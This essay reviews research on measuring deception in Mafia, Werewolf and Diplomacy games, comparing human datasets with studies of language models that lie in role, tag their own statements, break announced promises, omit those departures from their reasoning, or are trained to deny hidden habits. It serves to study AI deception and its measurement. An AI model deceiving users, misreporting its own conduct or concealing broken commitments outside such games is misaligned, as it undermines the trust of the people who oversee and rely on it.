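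A Mafia member spends each day pretending to look for the culprits. Many researchers therefore count everything a Mafia member writes as deceptive and everything a bystander writes as honest. These labels take little work to assign and don't depend on anyone admitting to a lie. Because the game assigns roles at random, any difference between the two groups' messages should come from the role, not from some players liking to lie more than others.

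Role labels are limited because they describe the player rather than the message. Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero (2022), in *Putting the Con in Context*, write that falsehoods and lies are properties of statements, whereas deceptive intent is a property of the speaker. Under role labels, a Mafia member's greeting counts as deceptive even though it is not a lie, and a bystander's false accusation counts as honest.

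### Two collections of human games

Ibraheem and colleagues recruited 460 people through Mechanical Turk and paid them $2.50 a game, plus $5 an hour for time spent waiting for other players. They watched a video about the rules and had to pass a quiz before playing. They played by text chat under invented names. The Mafia had one minute to talk each night, and everyone had two and a half minutes each day. The published data cover 44 games with 421 players, 87 of them Mafia members, and 2,162 messages.

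Some Mafia members pretended to know too little to vote ("It's a little early to tell"). Others cast suspicion on players they knew to be innocent, for instance by accusing someone of being too flippant about a death. The Mafia won about twice as often as the bystanders.

The other collection is much larger and comes from Mafiascum, an internet forum where one game day usually lasts two weeks. *The Mafiascum Dataset* (de Ruiter and Kachergis, 2018) merges all of a player's messages from a game into one document, and keeps 9,676 documents from 685 games. The documents average nearly 4,000 words. The dataset leaves out what players wrote in the 24 hours before their last post, because people who have just been voted out have no reason to keep pretending.

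Even with that much text, a player's role is hard to detect. De Ruiter and Kachergis trained a program to rank the documents by how likely the writer was to be in the Mafia. It placed a Mafia member above a bystander 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Only six of the 18 signs of lying taken from earlier research differed significantly between the two groups, and four of those differed in the opposite direction from the earlier findings. Mafia players may lie skilfully, or much of what they write may be honest, which would leave the program few traces of lying to detect.

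### The rules decide how many lies there are

Mafia members wrote 2,237 of the 9,676 Mafiascum documents, or 23%. That share reflects how many Mafia roles the forum's moderators dealt, so it doesn't measure how often players lied. It also depends on whether we count players or messages. In the games of Ibraheem and colleagues, the Mafia made up 21% of the players but wrote 36% of the messages, partly because the Mafia doesn't normally kill its own members and they therefore stay in the game longer.

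Other games produce much higher rates of deception. In Box of Lies, a segment of *The Tonight Show Starring Jimmy Fallon*, the host and a celebrity guest take turns describing an object hidden in a box, and the opponent guesses whether the description is true. Soldner, Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea collected 25 videos of the segment for *Box of Lies* and labelled 862 of the 1,049 utterances (82%) as deceptive. The annotators assumed that an utterance was deceptive unless it matched the object. Counted by round, the rate falls to 39 of 68 (57%). The game rewards lying about half the time, because an opponent could easily beat a player who always lied or never did.

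Some games require players to lie. For *Machine Learning-based Lie Detector applied to a Novel Annotated Game Dataset* (2021), Rodriguez Diaz, Aspandi and colleagues filmed students playing The Liar, in which players lay cards face down and announce the number on them. A player who accepts the previous claim must announce the same number, even if they have no such card. In the radio game Bluff the Listener, which Velutharambath and Klinger include in their merged collection, exactly one story in three is true.

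| Game | What gets a label | Labelled deceptive | What mainly sets the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia on Mechanical Turk | Players | 87 of 421 (21%) | Roles the researchers dealt |
| Mafia on Mafiascum | Player documents | 2,237 of 9,676 (23%) | Roles the moderators dealt |
| The Liar | Statements | 170 of 417 (41%) | Cards in the player's hand |
| Bluff the Listener | Stories | 502 of 753 (67%) | One true story in three |
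| Box of Lies | Utterances | 862 of 1,049 (82%) | The show's format and the labelling rule |

These percentages don't measure people's propensity to lie. If an AI system "lied" in 30% of its Mafia messages, counted by role, that wouldn't make it more or less honest than the people on Mafiascum. Researchers also can't check role labels statement by statement, a weakness that Borgese and colleagues found in 22 of the 41 datasets in their archive.

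*Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (Kang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) labelled each statement separately in recorded games of One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a short version of Mafia, and got very different results. A language model compared each utterance with what the speaker privately knew at that moment and marked it true, false or neutral. Human checkers agreed with 96.6% of a sample of the labels. In the games between novices, 84.5% of the 819 utterances were neutral, meaning they were questions, guesses, opinions or other remarks that the speaker's knowledge could not show to be false. At most 15.5% of the utterances, counting all players, could have been lies.

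How often players' checkable claims are false varies with experience. When novices declared their identity, 19% of the declarations were false, compared with 52% for experienced players. These rates depend partly on the roles, since a werewolf has more reason to lie about its identity than a villager, but unlike role labels, they also reflect what players chose to say.

### GPT-4o among copies of itself

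In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) used the Mafia games of Ibraheem and colleagues as a human baseline for GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. They defined everything a Mafia member says as a lie, so instead of counting lies, they measured how hard the Mafia members were to find.

Kao and colleagues ran 35 games, each with two copies of GPT-4o as Mafia members and eight as bystanders. Each copy repeatedly decided whether to write a message or wait, so the players didn't speak in a fixed order. They kept 28 of the 44 human games and dropped the rest because people had not voted or had run into technical problems. GPT-4-Turbo, another OpenAI model, then read the transcripts, with the roles of voted-out players removed, and guessed which two players were the Mafia.

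It read each game several times, first up to the end of day 1, then up to the end of day 2, and so on. The 35 AI games produced 111 transcripts and the 28 human games produced 87. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Kao and colleagues report.

| Transcript up to | At least one Mafia member found, AI games | At least one found, human games | Both found, AI games | Both found, human games |
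|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 11 of 35 (31%) | 13 of 28 (46%) | 0 | 3 |
| Day 2 | 18 of 35 (51%) | 16 of 28 (57%) | 3 | 3 |
| Day 3 | 22 of 32 (69%) | 17 of 23 (74%) | 4 | 4 |
| Day 4 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 5 of 8 (63%) | 2 | 1 |
| All transcripts | 52.3% | 58.6% | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% | 2.2% | 2.6% |

GPT-4-Turbo found the Mafia less often in the AI games than in the human ones. Kao and colleagues conclude that language models "blend in better and thus deceive more effectively".

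### The gap is smaller than its margin of error

The gap between 52.3% and 58.6% is about 6 points. If all the transcripts were independent of each other, its standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.523 \times 0.477}{111} + \frac{0.586 \times 0.414}{87}} \approx 0.071$$

or about 7 points. A gap normally has to be about twice its standard error before researchers rule out chance, which here means 14 points. The difference in finding both Mafia members is no firmer, at 4.5 points with a standard error of 4.4, and it rests on 9 AI transcripts and 11 human ones.

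The transcripts are also far from independent. A transcript up to day 3 includes the whole transcript up to day 2, so a Mafia member who gave themselves away early probably counts two or three times. If each game provided only as much information as one transcript, the standard error would be nearly 13 points. The true standard error is somewhere between 7 and 13 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 6 points, researchers would need roughly 950 games on each side, judged once each.

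Chance rates also differ because the human games had slightly fewer players. GPT-4-Turbo beat chance by 14.5 points on the AI games and by 18.3 points on the human ones, so adjusting for chance narrows the gap to about 4 points.

Kao and colleagues write that the result holds regardless of the game day, but on day 4 it reverses. GPT-4-Turbo found at least one Mafia member in 78% of the AI games that lasted that long and in 63% of the human ones, and it also found both members more often in the AI games. The comparison includes only 17 games, so the reversal is no better evidence than the overall gap, but it contradicts the claim of consistency.

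### A night that the AI games lacked

Most of the gap comes from day 1. Without the day 1 transcripts, GPT-4-Turbo found at least one Mafia member in 62% of the AI transcripts and 64% of the human ones.

Kao and colleagues started their games with a day, whereas the instructions Ibraheem and colleagues gave their players put the night first. So by the first discussion in a human game, the Mafia had already killed someone, almost certainly a bystander. With ten players, two of them in the Mafia, naming two at random finds at least one Mafia member 37.8% of the time. The chance rises to 41.7% if the reader can rule out one player and 46.4% if the reader can rule out two.

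Silence is a similar clue. In the 44 games of Ibraheem and colleagues, 72 players never wrote anything, and 69 of them were bystanders. Many were probably killed on the first night, before they could speak. A reader who ignored the silent players would have about eight suspects per game and would find at least one Mafia member about 46% of the time by guessing. GPT-4-Turbo had the same success rate on day 1 of the human games. It may have missed these clues, and the 16 games that Kao and colleagues dropped may have held many of the silent players. Still, the clues, which have nothing to do with how well anyone lied, could alone produce a gap of this size.

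Comparing transcripts with the same number of nights reverses the result. AI transcripts up to day 2 are then paired with human transcripts up to day 1, and GPT-4-Turbo did better on the AI games (51% against 46%). It also did better on AI day 3 than on human day 2 (69% against 57%), and on AI day 4 than on human day 3 (78% against 74%). This comparison isn't fair either, because the AI transcripts now include an extra day of talk and voting, and no way of pairing these games matches both the nights and the days.

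### Thirty thousand words against four hundred

The GPT-4o players sent an average of 269 messages per game, with 110 words in each, while the human players sent 73 messages of about 6 words. That is roughly 29,500 words per AI game and about 430 per human game. The AI games had about eight minutes of daytime discussion, so the GPT-4o players wrote about 3,700 words a minute, far more than people could read.

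Kao and colleagues considered whether the transcripts were too long for GPT-4-Turbo to handle. They argue against this because it did better with each additional day of text. But each day also adds votes and a night's killing, which help to identify the Mafia at any transcript length. The improvement therefore doesn't rule out that GPT-4-Turbo would have done better on AI games of 430 words. The extra length could equally have helped it, by giving the Mafia more chances to slip up. Telling the agents to write like people in a chat room would have removed the problem.

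The human players were also not trying very hard to deceive. They were strangers earning $2.50, and a Mafia member who typed six words at a time could not easily tell an elaborate lie. Beating them would not show that GPT-4o deceives better than practised players such as those on Mafiascum.

### One language model reading another

GPT-4-Turbo's score depends on the bystanders and its own skill as well as on the liars. In the AI games, the same model played all ten roles, so the bystanders and the Mafia wrote in much the same style, and a Mafia member could blend in without lying especially well. Human players differ more from one another, which may have made some of them stand out.

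GPT-4-Turbo's mistakes in identifying the Mafia are ambiguous too. In one AI game, it correctly named River as a Mafia member but wrongly named Elliot as River's partner, even though Elliot had accused River and voted against him. Kao and colleagues take this as evidence that the AI Mafia deceived subtly, but a poor reader would make the same mistake with clumsy liars. Three of the five reasons GPT-4-Turbo gave for its answer about another game concerned votes and killings, so its score is a doubtful measure of deception through language.

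Kang and colleagues found that language models judge such games badly. GPT-4o correctly labelled only 28% of the novices' true and false statements, less than the 33% expected from random labelling, and the models tended to label these statements neutral. Kang and colleagues didn't test GPT-4-Turbo, which did beat chance at finding Mafia members, though that is a different task from judging statements. But human readers might rank the AI and human games differently, and Kao and colleagues didn't have any humans judge them.

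A more direct measure is whether the lies worked on the other players. The human Mafia won about two games in three. Kao and colleagues report no win rate for the GPT-4o Mafia, although their game records should contain it.

### Newer models

GPT-4o was an old model by December 2026. Newer models reason better and keep track of long conversations more reliably, so even a solid result for GPT-4o would be a poor guide to them.

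Some researchers have tested newer models in similar games, but against other models. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) uses a small version of the game called Mini-Mafia and scores each model by its number of wins in 100 games alongside a fixed set of other models. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 played a Mafia member, Alice, who opened the discussion by expressing dismay at the death of Charlie, whom she had killed. Bob, the detective, had investigated Alice that night, but the players arrested him instead of her. Scores like these rank the models but don't show how a person would have done in Alice's place.

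*Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) compares Chinese Werewolf dialogue written by language models in different roles. The paper acknowledges that the role labels don't establish whether any individual statement is true. The study also had no human players, so it can't show whether the differences it found are specific to language models or common to anyone who plays a werewolf.

### People and a language model in the same game

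Having people and the model play together avoids several of these problems, because they have the same rules, time and opponents. In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) ran 21 Mafia games in which 64 people, most of whom played more than once, shared a chat with one agent built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. The agent was instructed to write short, casual messages, and it waited one second per word before posting to imitate typing.

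The agent sent about as many messages as a human player (4.3 per day against 4.5), but its messages were longer (11 words against 4). It won about as often as the human players, both as a bystander and as a Mafia member. The Mafia result is weak evidence, because with about eight players per game and usually two Mafia members, the agent should have drawn that role in only five or six of the 21 games, and it would have shared its wins with a human partner.

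The players knew that one of them was a machine, and afterwards 59.6% of their answers correctly named it. Eckhaus and colleagues describe this as a struggle to detect the agent, but it is about four times the accuracy of guessing. Each person had about seven other players to choose from, so a guess would have been right about 15% of the time. On average, players rated the agent's similarity to a human 2.6 out of 5.

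The study doesn't label lies, so it can't show whether the GPT-4o agents lied more or less than people did, or whether people believed them more readily. But it suggests that the agents might have fared poorly among people, because the most talkative player in a discussion was the most likely to be voted out, and a player who posted 110 words at a time would have been the most talkative by a wide margin.

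*Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) reverses the usual roles by making the AI players the hidden team. Three people and three AI players share a chat room, and the people win by voting out all the AI players. The study examines how middle school students identify the AI players, which is a different skill from catching a lie. Labeling messages by role would count everything the AI players say as deceptive. But the instructions that govern when an agent speaks tell it that it is one of the three humans. If the agent then claims to be human, it is repeating what it was told, which need not be a lie under the traditional definition of lying.

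## Language models that label their own statements in Werewolf

Role labels don't show which of a player's statements are deceptive. In the 2020 Diplomacy study, players labeled their own statements, and two later studies had language models do something similar in Werewolf. After each statement, the model that made it tagged it as deceptive or not, and the other players judged the same statement. No people played in either Werewolf study, but these tags and judgments are the closest AI counterparts to sender and receiver labels.

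### How WOLF collects self-tags

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) had language models play Werewolf in groups of two Werewolves, four Villagers, a Seer and a Doctor. Each night the Seer learns one player's role, and the Doctor protects one player from the Werewolves. During the day, the players bid from 0 to 10 for the chance to speak.

Each model reasons in a scratchpad that the researchers can read but the other players can't. In one illustration, a Werewolf writes there that Emma is defending it and is probably a Villager, while telling the group that Raj's hesitation is suspicious.

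Whenever a player speaks in the debate or explains a vote, the same model privately records whether the statement was deceptive, how confident it is in that judgement, and why. It also picks one of four types of deception: omission (leaving out something relevant), distortion (exaggerating or reframing true information), misdirection (drawing attention elsewhere), or fabrication (inventing something false). A Villager who keeps a suspicion to itself can therefore count as deceptive, although it has not lied in the sense that Peskov and colleagues explained to their Diplomacy players.

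The other players answer the same questions about the statement and add a suspicion score $s$, from 0 (full trust) to 1 (certain that it is deceptive). The software then updates each observer's running suspicion of the speaker:

$$D_{\text{new}} = 0.7 \times s + 0.3 \times D_{\text{old}}$$

If an observer's running score for a player is 0.20 and the player's next statement scores 0.90, the running score rises to 0.69. If the one after that scores 0.20, it falls to 0.35. Agarwal and colleagues wanted past impressions to temper overreactions, but with these weights the running score mostly reflects the latest statement.

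### Two sets of results that do not fit together

In their abstract, Agarwal and colleagues report 7,320 statements from 100 games, with Werewolves deceiving in 31% of their turns. The version on the website of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, gives 7,230, probably because someone swapped two digits. In their results section, they report far fewer statements and far more deception.

| Part of *WOLF* | Statements | Self-tagged as deceptive |
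|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 7,320 | 31% of Werewolf turns |
| Summary of results | 324 | 69.4% |
| Breakdown by role | 324 | 235 (72.5%) |
| Breakdown by type of deception | 710 | 284 (40%) |

The average game had 32.4 analysed statements, so 324 statements would come from ten games. The reported outcomes also suggest ten games, since the Werewolves won 70%, the Villagers won 10%, and 20% had no winner. With 100 games, all three percentages would be multiples of ten only about 1% of the time. But the reported computing time of 21 hours fits 100 games of 12 or 13 minutes each, so the tables may cover only a tenth of the games.

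The 31% could also be a mistake. If speakers tagged 69.4% of statements as deceptive, they tagged 30.6% as honest, which rounds to 31%. This may be a coincidence, but nothing else in the results comes near 31% for Werewolves. They tagged 56 of their 74 statements (76%) as deceptive.

The set of 324 statements is more credible because it is consistent with a separate table of 1,711 observer judgements. That is about five judgements per statement, which is plausible for a game that starts with eight players and loses some as it goes on. About 72% of the judgements concern statements that their speakers had tagged as deceptive, close to the rate in the breakdown by role.

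Even these figures are hard to use as a measure of lying. Villagers tagged 107 of their 150 statements (71%) as deceptive, nearly as large a share as the Werewolves, although a Villager has no secret to protect. The difference between the two roles could easily be due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the Villagers' tags to hedging and cautious omissions. If that is right, the tags mostly record that a player said less than it could have, as nearly everyone does in a guessing game. The paper also doesn't name the language model, so nobody can check whether another model would tag itself the same way.

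The observers did little better than guessing. According to the counts in the table, they flagged 57% of the statements that speakers had tagged as deceptive and 44% of the others. That is a skill score ($d'$) of about 0.33, compared with 0.77 for the human receivers in the Diplomacy test games. Because 72% of the judgements concerned deceptive statements, flagging at random would have given about the same precision as the 71–73% that Agarwal and colleagues emphasise. The counts give a precision of 77% and an accuracy of 57%, not the published 72% and 52%. In the breakdown by type of deception, observers flagged 51% of the statements that speakers had tagged as truthful and only 40% of the fabrications.

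### Triadic Werewolf

*Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) reused WOLF's software for a ten-player version with two Werewolves, six Villagers, a Doctor and a Jester. The Jester wins only if the others vote it out, so it tries to look guilty. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B each played 20 games, with the same model in every role. All three were old by December 2026. In half the games, the Jester also received notes on tactics from earlier games.

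Speakers tagged their own statements much as in WOLF, but had three more types of deception to choose from, including agreeing with others just to blend in. These data are much more consistent than WOLF's, and the statements listed by role and model add up to the 3,992 that Mittal reports. The table below combines the games with and without the Jester's notes. The first figure in each cell is the share of statements that speakers tagged as deceptive, and the second is the average share of observers who flagged them.

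| Role | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | 0% / 9% | 2% / 19% | 6% / 27% |
| Doctor | 12% / 17% | 43% / 56% | 23% / 39% |
| Werewolf | 99.5% / 84% | 100% / 94% | 94% / 89% |
| Jester | 98% / 87% | 100% / 91% | 88% / 86% |

In *Triadic Werewolf*, Villagers tagged 62 of their 2,111 statements (3%) as deceptive, while Villagers in WOLF tagged 71% of theirs. The two studies used the same basic game and asked nearly the same question, and the longer list of deception types in *Triadic Werewolf* should have made it easier to call a statement deceptive. The difference almost certainly comes from the models and the wording of their instructions, because it is hard to believe that one group of Villagers deceived 24 times as often as the other. A self-tag rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model and the prompt.

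The Werewolves tagged 927 of their 953 statements (97%) as deceptive. Labeling every Werewolf statement deceptive would give nearly the same result, so their self-tags add almost no information beyond the role. The Doctor's tags are more informative. The Doctor was told to speak like a Villager and hide its role, and models in that role tagged from 12% (GPT-4.1) to 43% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of their statements as deceptive. The models may have played the role differently or disagreed about whether keeping a secret is deceptive.

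### Model observers and human receivers

Mittal finds that observers flagged Werewolves and Jesters as deceptive slightly less often than these players tagged themselves, and flagged Villagers more often than Villagers tagged themselves, by up to 21 percentage points. She concludes that Werewolves hide better than they think and that the group misjudges honest players. However, the directions of these gaps are almost guaranteed, because observers can hardly flag more statements than speakers who tag nearly all of their own as deceptive, or fewer than speakers who tag nearly none. Human receivers show gaps in the same directions for the same reason.

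The model observers in Werewolf were much more suspicious than the human players in Diplomacy. In the Diplomacy test games, people noticed 20% of lies and wrongly suspected 5.5% of true messages. The models flagged 84–94% of what Werewolves said and 9–27% of what Villagers said. Levine's truth-default theory would not predict this, but the theory is about people, and the games differ in ways that favour suspicion. Speakers tagged about 39% of all statements in the Werewolf games as deceptive, compared with 5% of messages in Diplomacy.

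Mittal's instructions to observers also encourage suspicion. Each observer is asked to consider what role the speaker might have and whether the statement benefits the Werewolves, and the instructions include the observer's earlier assessments of that speaker. A flag may therefore reflect a guess about the speaker more than a judgement of the sentence. An observer who has decided that Joy is a Werewolf will probably flag whatever Joy says next. One observer of each Werewolf is its partner, who knows its role. The Jester wants to look guilty, so a high flag rate for the Jester is a sign that its act is working.

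When GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V3.1, as an observer, flagged a statement with at least 95% confidence, the flag matched the speaker's own tag 99–100% of the time. Mittal suggests that other researchers could treat such flags as established fact. But the observer and the speaker are the same model, so they can agree on a label that a person would reject.

### Whether a self-tag shows intent

Self-tags share some of the strengths of human sender labels as evidence of intent. The model labels each of its own statements right after making it, before anyone has replied. The other players never see the tag, so an honest answer can't hurt the model in the game. Models also have less reason than Diplomacy players to mark a doubtful message as honest out of boredom or pride.

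The way the tag is produced weakens the comparison with Diplomacy. Mittal's software asks the model for it in a separate call that includes the statement, the game context, the player's role and its private notes. A language model carries nothing over between calls except text, so the tagging call has no access to what led the model to write the statement unless the notes mention it. A Diplomacy player remembers meaning to deceive Germany, whereas the model has to infer its earlier intention from the text it is given. In that respect, a self-tag is like the verdict of an outside judge who can read the player's notes.

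The wording of the request also encourages over-labelling. It tells the model its role and asks it to analyse "your own deception" step by step, including whether it hid information that benefits its team. A Werewolf hides such information whenever it speaks, so a model that follows the instructions will tag every statement, even an accurate remark about yesterday's vote.

Many deceptive statements in such games contain nothing false. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests methods for detecting AI lies, uses Werewolf games among seven models in which a separate judge checked each public statement. Its dataset includes 1,457 Werewolf statements in which the judge found no falsehood, but the dataset is balanced by design, so it can't be used to estimate how common such statements are. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies AI agents playing Among Us, a game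 about impostors on a spaceship. In that study, 91.2% of deceptive utterances were equivocation, meaning vague or misleading remarks that the speaker could later defend, and only 2.2% were falsifications. Human coders agreed on these labels 73% of the time, so the categories are hard to tell apart even for people.

People also apply different standards when they label their own statements, as Italy's and Germany's labels showed in the 2020 Diplomacy games. But those differences partly average out across 84 seats. When one model fills every seat in a game, a single standard for deception applies to every statement.

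### Tests that have been run, and tests that have not

The most encouraging result comes from a different setting. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) put models under pressure to lie and labelled an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model otherwise indicated it believed. It then removed the pressure and asked the models whether they had lied. Their answers agreed with the labels in 83.6% of cases, which suggests that models can often recognise their own lies after the fact. But the comparison left out evasive answers, which are the most common kind in these games. MASK also tried to take the model out of character, whereas Mittal's request begins by reminding the model which character it is playing.

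Llama 3.3 70B gives more cause for concern. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked models about hidden habits that nobody had trained into them, such as inventing citations. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly admitted to them on 17.5–20% of the questions, while two of Alibaba's Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. The questions were about training, not about a statement the model had just made, so the error rate doesn't apply directly to self-tags. But the Llama Villagers had the highest self-tag rate of the three models in *Triadic Werewolf*, and if some of those tags were false admissions, Llama would look more dishonest than it was.

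The opposite error is also possible. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to keep a hidden habit and deny it when asked. A model like that would tag its lies as honest, and a researcher who relied on self-tags would conclude that it was unusually truthful. Cooney and colleagues also point out that role-play may lead a model to sincerely adopt a false belief, in which case its false statement isn't a lie. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that what 25 models reported about their general dispositions was a poor predictor of how they behaved in specific scenarios.

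Researchers could check whether the Werewolf tags agree with the reasoning in the scratchpad, but neither Agarwal and colleagues nor Mittal reports doing so. Mittal's tagging call already includes the scratchpad, so some agreement is built in. A fairer check would have a separate judge read only what the model wrote before it spoke, and would hide those notes from the model when it tags the statement. Researchers could adapt the scale in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), where a judge model reads the reasoning of a model that has gone back on a public announcement and scores from 1 to 5 how openly the model acknowledges this in its reasoning.

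Recording the plan before the statement would be better still. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write a private plan, make a public announcement and then choose an action. In the games with the most deception, models had already planned to break over 90% of the announcements they broke, but for GPT-5.2 in one other game, the figure was 4.5%. A plan written beforehand can't be a later rationalisation of the announcement, though Shi and colleagues caution that it is still generated text and may not reflect the computation behind the choice.

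To test how much a tag depends on the assigned role, a researcher could have a model tag the same statement, such as "I think we should wait before voting", once as a Villager and once as a Werewolf, with everything else the same. If the tag changes, the role caused the change. Both tags could still be right, since the same words can be honest from one player and deceptive from another, but a model whose tag changes on every statement is only repeating its role label. The closest experiment so far, in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, examined what models say rather than how they tag it. Six models spoke at the same points in the same games, first as ordinary villagers and then as wolves instructed to talk like villagers. The wolves used more words expressing certainty and more emotional emphasis, although their public context was identical.

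The request to label a statement could also hide who made it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) compares asking a model to check an answer for falsehoods when the answer is presented as its own and when it is presented as another model's. In Werewolf, the same comparison would show whether a model knows anything about its own statements that it couldn't infer as an outside reader with the same notes. If its labels were the same in both cases, there would be little reason to call them self-reports.

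Repeating the tagging would show how much of it is random noise. Mittal ran every call at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves considerable randomness in a model's output, and neither study reports tagging the same statement twice. Cooney and colleagues found that rewording "did you lie?" only moved median accuracy from 0.82 to 0.79, but they were measuring a detector that reads the model's internal activity as it answers, and the answers themselves may be less stable. Both Werewolf studies released their logs, so the test needs no new games. Tagging each of Mittal's 3,992 statements ten times as a Villager and ten times as a Werewolf would take about 80,000 short calls.

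## Broken promises by language models

Researchers can check a promise, unlike a self-tag, against what the player does next. Several groups have done this to measure how often language models fail to do what they said they would. Most of the rates they report are between 30% and 70%, far above any lie rate from the labelled Diplomacy games. But none of these experiments included human players, and the rates measure very different things.

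### Promises in Diplomacy

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets language models play Diplomacy, including the negotiation, without special training. To measure reliability, the researchers followed four models through eight games each, with the tracked model always playing France.

Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o acted as judges. The first looked for promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types: staying neutral, defending or not attacking someone, attacking together, and supporting another player's units. If it found several, the researchers kept only the one it was most confident about. The second judge compared that promise with France's next orders and marked it as kept or broken. Failing to act counted as breaking a promise.

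| Share of promises broken | Neutrality | Defence | Joint attack | Support | All promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 19% | 60% | 66% | 34% |
| Qwen3 | 25% | 34% | 62% | 74% | 44% |
| Mistral Small | 23% | 29% | 78% | 76% | 46% |
| Kimi K2 | 30% | 49% | 62% | 72% | 51% |

The last column averages the other four, weighted by how often each model made each type of promise. It closely matches the averages Duffy and colleagues report for Gemini 2.5 Flash (35.2%) and Kimi K2 (51.2%). The rates differ partly because the models made different kinds of promises. Nearly half of Kimi K2's promises concerned joint attacks, compared with a quarter of Gemini's. With Gemini's mix of promises, the other three models would have broken between 45% and 48% of theirs, so only Gemini's rate would differ much from the rest.

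All four models kept most of their promises of neutrality and broke most of their promises to attack or support. Duffy and colleagues interpret this as an emerging understanding of strategic cost, with models breaking the promises that would most limit their freedom. Inaction could also explain the pattern, because a player who does nothing keeps every promise of neutrality and breaks every promise to attack or support. These models often did nothing, and many of the smaller ones ordered their units to hold more than half the time. Mistral Small, which issued 59% hold orders in a separate test of the basic instructions, also broke the largest share of its promises to attack, though it made few of them.

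Promises of support are also harder to keep because the list of possible orders that the software gives each model leaves out orders supporting another country's units. The model has to work those out from the map. In the main test of playing strength, the game engine rejected 6–14% of orders as invalid. A model that meant to help Germany but wrote a faulty order could easily be counted as having betrayed Germany.

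The software collects evidence that could distinguish these cases. After negotiating, each model writes a private summary that includes the moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to carry them out. A researcher could use these summaries to find out how many of its broken promises the model had already planned to break.

Duffy and colleagues quote a private note in their most vivid example of betrayal. Kimi K2, playing France, demanded in autumn 1906 that Italy withdraw two armies and offered peace in return. Italy complied fully, but France invaded in spring 1908. In the note, France justifies the invasion by the position of the armies and doesn't mention the agreement. The second judge checks only the orders that immediately follow a promise, so this betrayal would not count as a broken promise unless France had repeated its offer in the meantime.

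The judges are hard to assess. Duffy and colleagues ran GPT-4o three times on 50 messages, with different amounts of randomness, and the runs agreed 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. These figures imply that runs that assigned labels at random, but used each label equally often as the real runs did, would have agreed about 68% of the time. The runs would also agree on any mistake that GPT-4o makes consistently, and the researchers report no check against human labels.

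### Why a share of promises is not a share of messages

Suppose a player sends 100 messages, ten of which contain a promise, and breaks four of those promises. The player has broken 40% of their promises, but only 4% of their messages contain a broken promise. If the player sends another 100 messages with no promises in them, the second figure falls to 2% and the first stays the same. Duffy and colleagues don't report how many messages or promises their shares are based on, so we can't convert them into a rate per message.

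Converting the human figures into a rate per promise works no better, because the result depends on which messages count as promises. In the 24 games with Cicero, the detector found 35 broken commitments in 2,276 messages between people, or 1.5%. Annotators for that study also marked up messages from other human games. About half of those messages contained some kind of planned move, but only 7% described one completely. People broke about 3% of their promises if half of the 2,276 messages contained one, and about 22% if only 7% did.

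Both estimates are lower than the share for any of the four models, but the definitions of a promise differ too much to compare them. The detector for the human games looked for specific moves. GPT-4o had instructions to treat phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should..." as implicit agreements, and to count conditional promises. The second judge had no instruction to check whether the other player met the condition. People would probably have a much higher rate if the same judges read their messages. Running the judges on the human games would be cheap, because the messages and orders already exist.

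### Announcements that the researchers wrote

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* uses six much simpler games, in which three to five players each announce a move and then secretly choose what to do. In one game, fishermen share a lake and each can catch up to five fish. If three fishermen catch more than nine in total, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. The researchers tested nine models, one at a time, on the possible combinations of announcements. On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. A judge, GPT-5.1, read the explanation that came with each departure.

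| Model | Departed from the announcement | Departures where the explanation never mentions it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 39% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.7% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.9% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% | 26% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6% | 19% |
| GPT-5-nano | 55.5% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54.0% | 47% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 59% |

The researchers call every departure from an announced action a lie, but the models had not announced anything. The prompt contains the line "You publicly announced: catch 2 fish" and a question about how many fish the model will catch. A lie, as traditionally defined, requires a statement, and the model makes none to the other players. It is more like someone who takes over a seat halfway through a game of Diplomacy and learns what the previous player promised. Ignoring that promise might be unfair to the others,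 but it wouldn't be a lie.

Some of these "lies" help everyone. In the researchers' worked example, the model has supposedly announced two fish and the other two players have announced four each. If the model kept to its announcement, the total would reach ten and destroy the lake. Catching only one fish would save the lake but still count as a lie.

The researchers assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same choices. They argue that a model that departs from an assigned announcement would probably also depart from its own. Shi and colleagues found in *When Agents Lie* that models do break announcements they wrote themselves, but the rate could be quite different, since a model can choose an announcement it would keep.

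The assigned announcements also make the average hard to interpret. Three of the games offer two options and the other three offer six, and the researchers paired every possible announcement with every situation. A model that took no notice of its own announcement would therefore depart from it half the time in the first three games and five times out of six in the others. The average over the six games would be

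$$\frac{3 \times 50\% + 3 \times 83.3\%}{6} = 66.7\%$$

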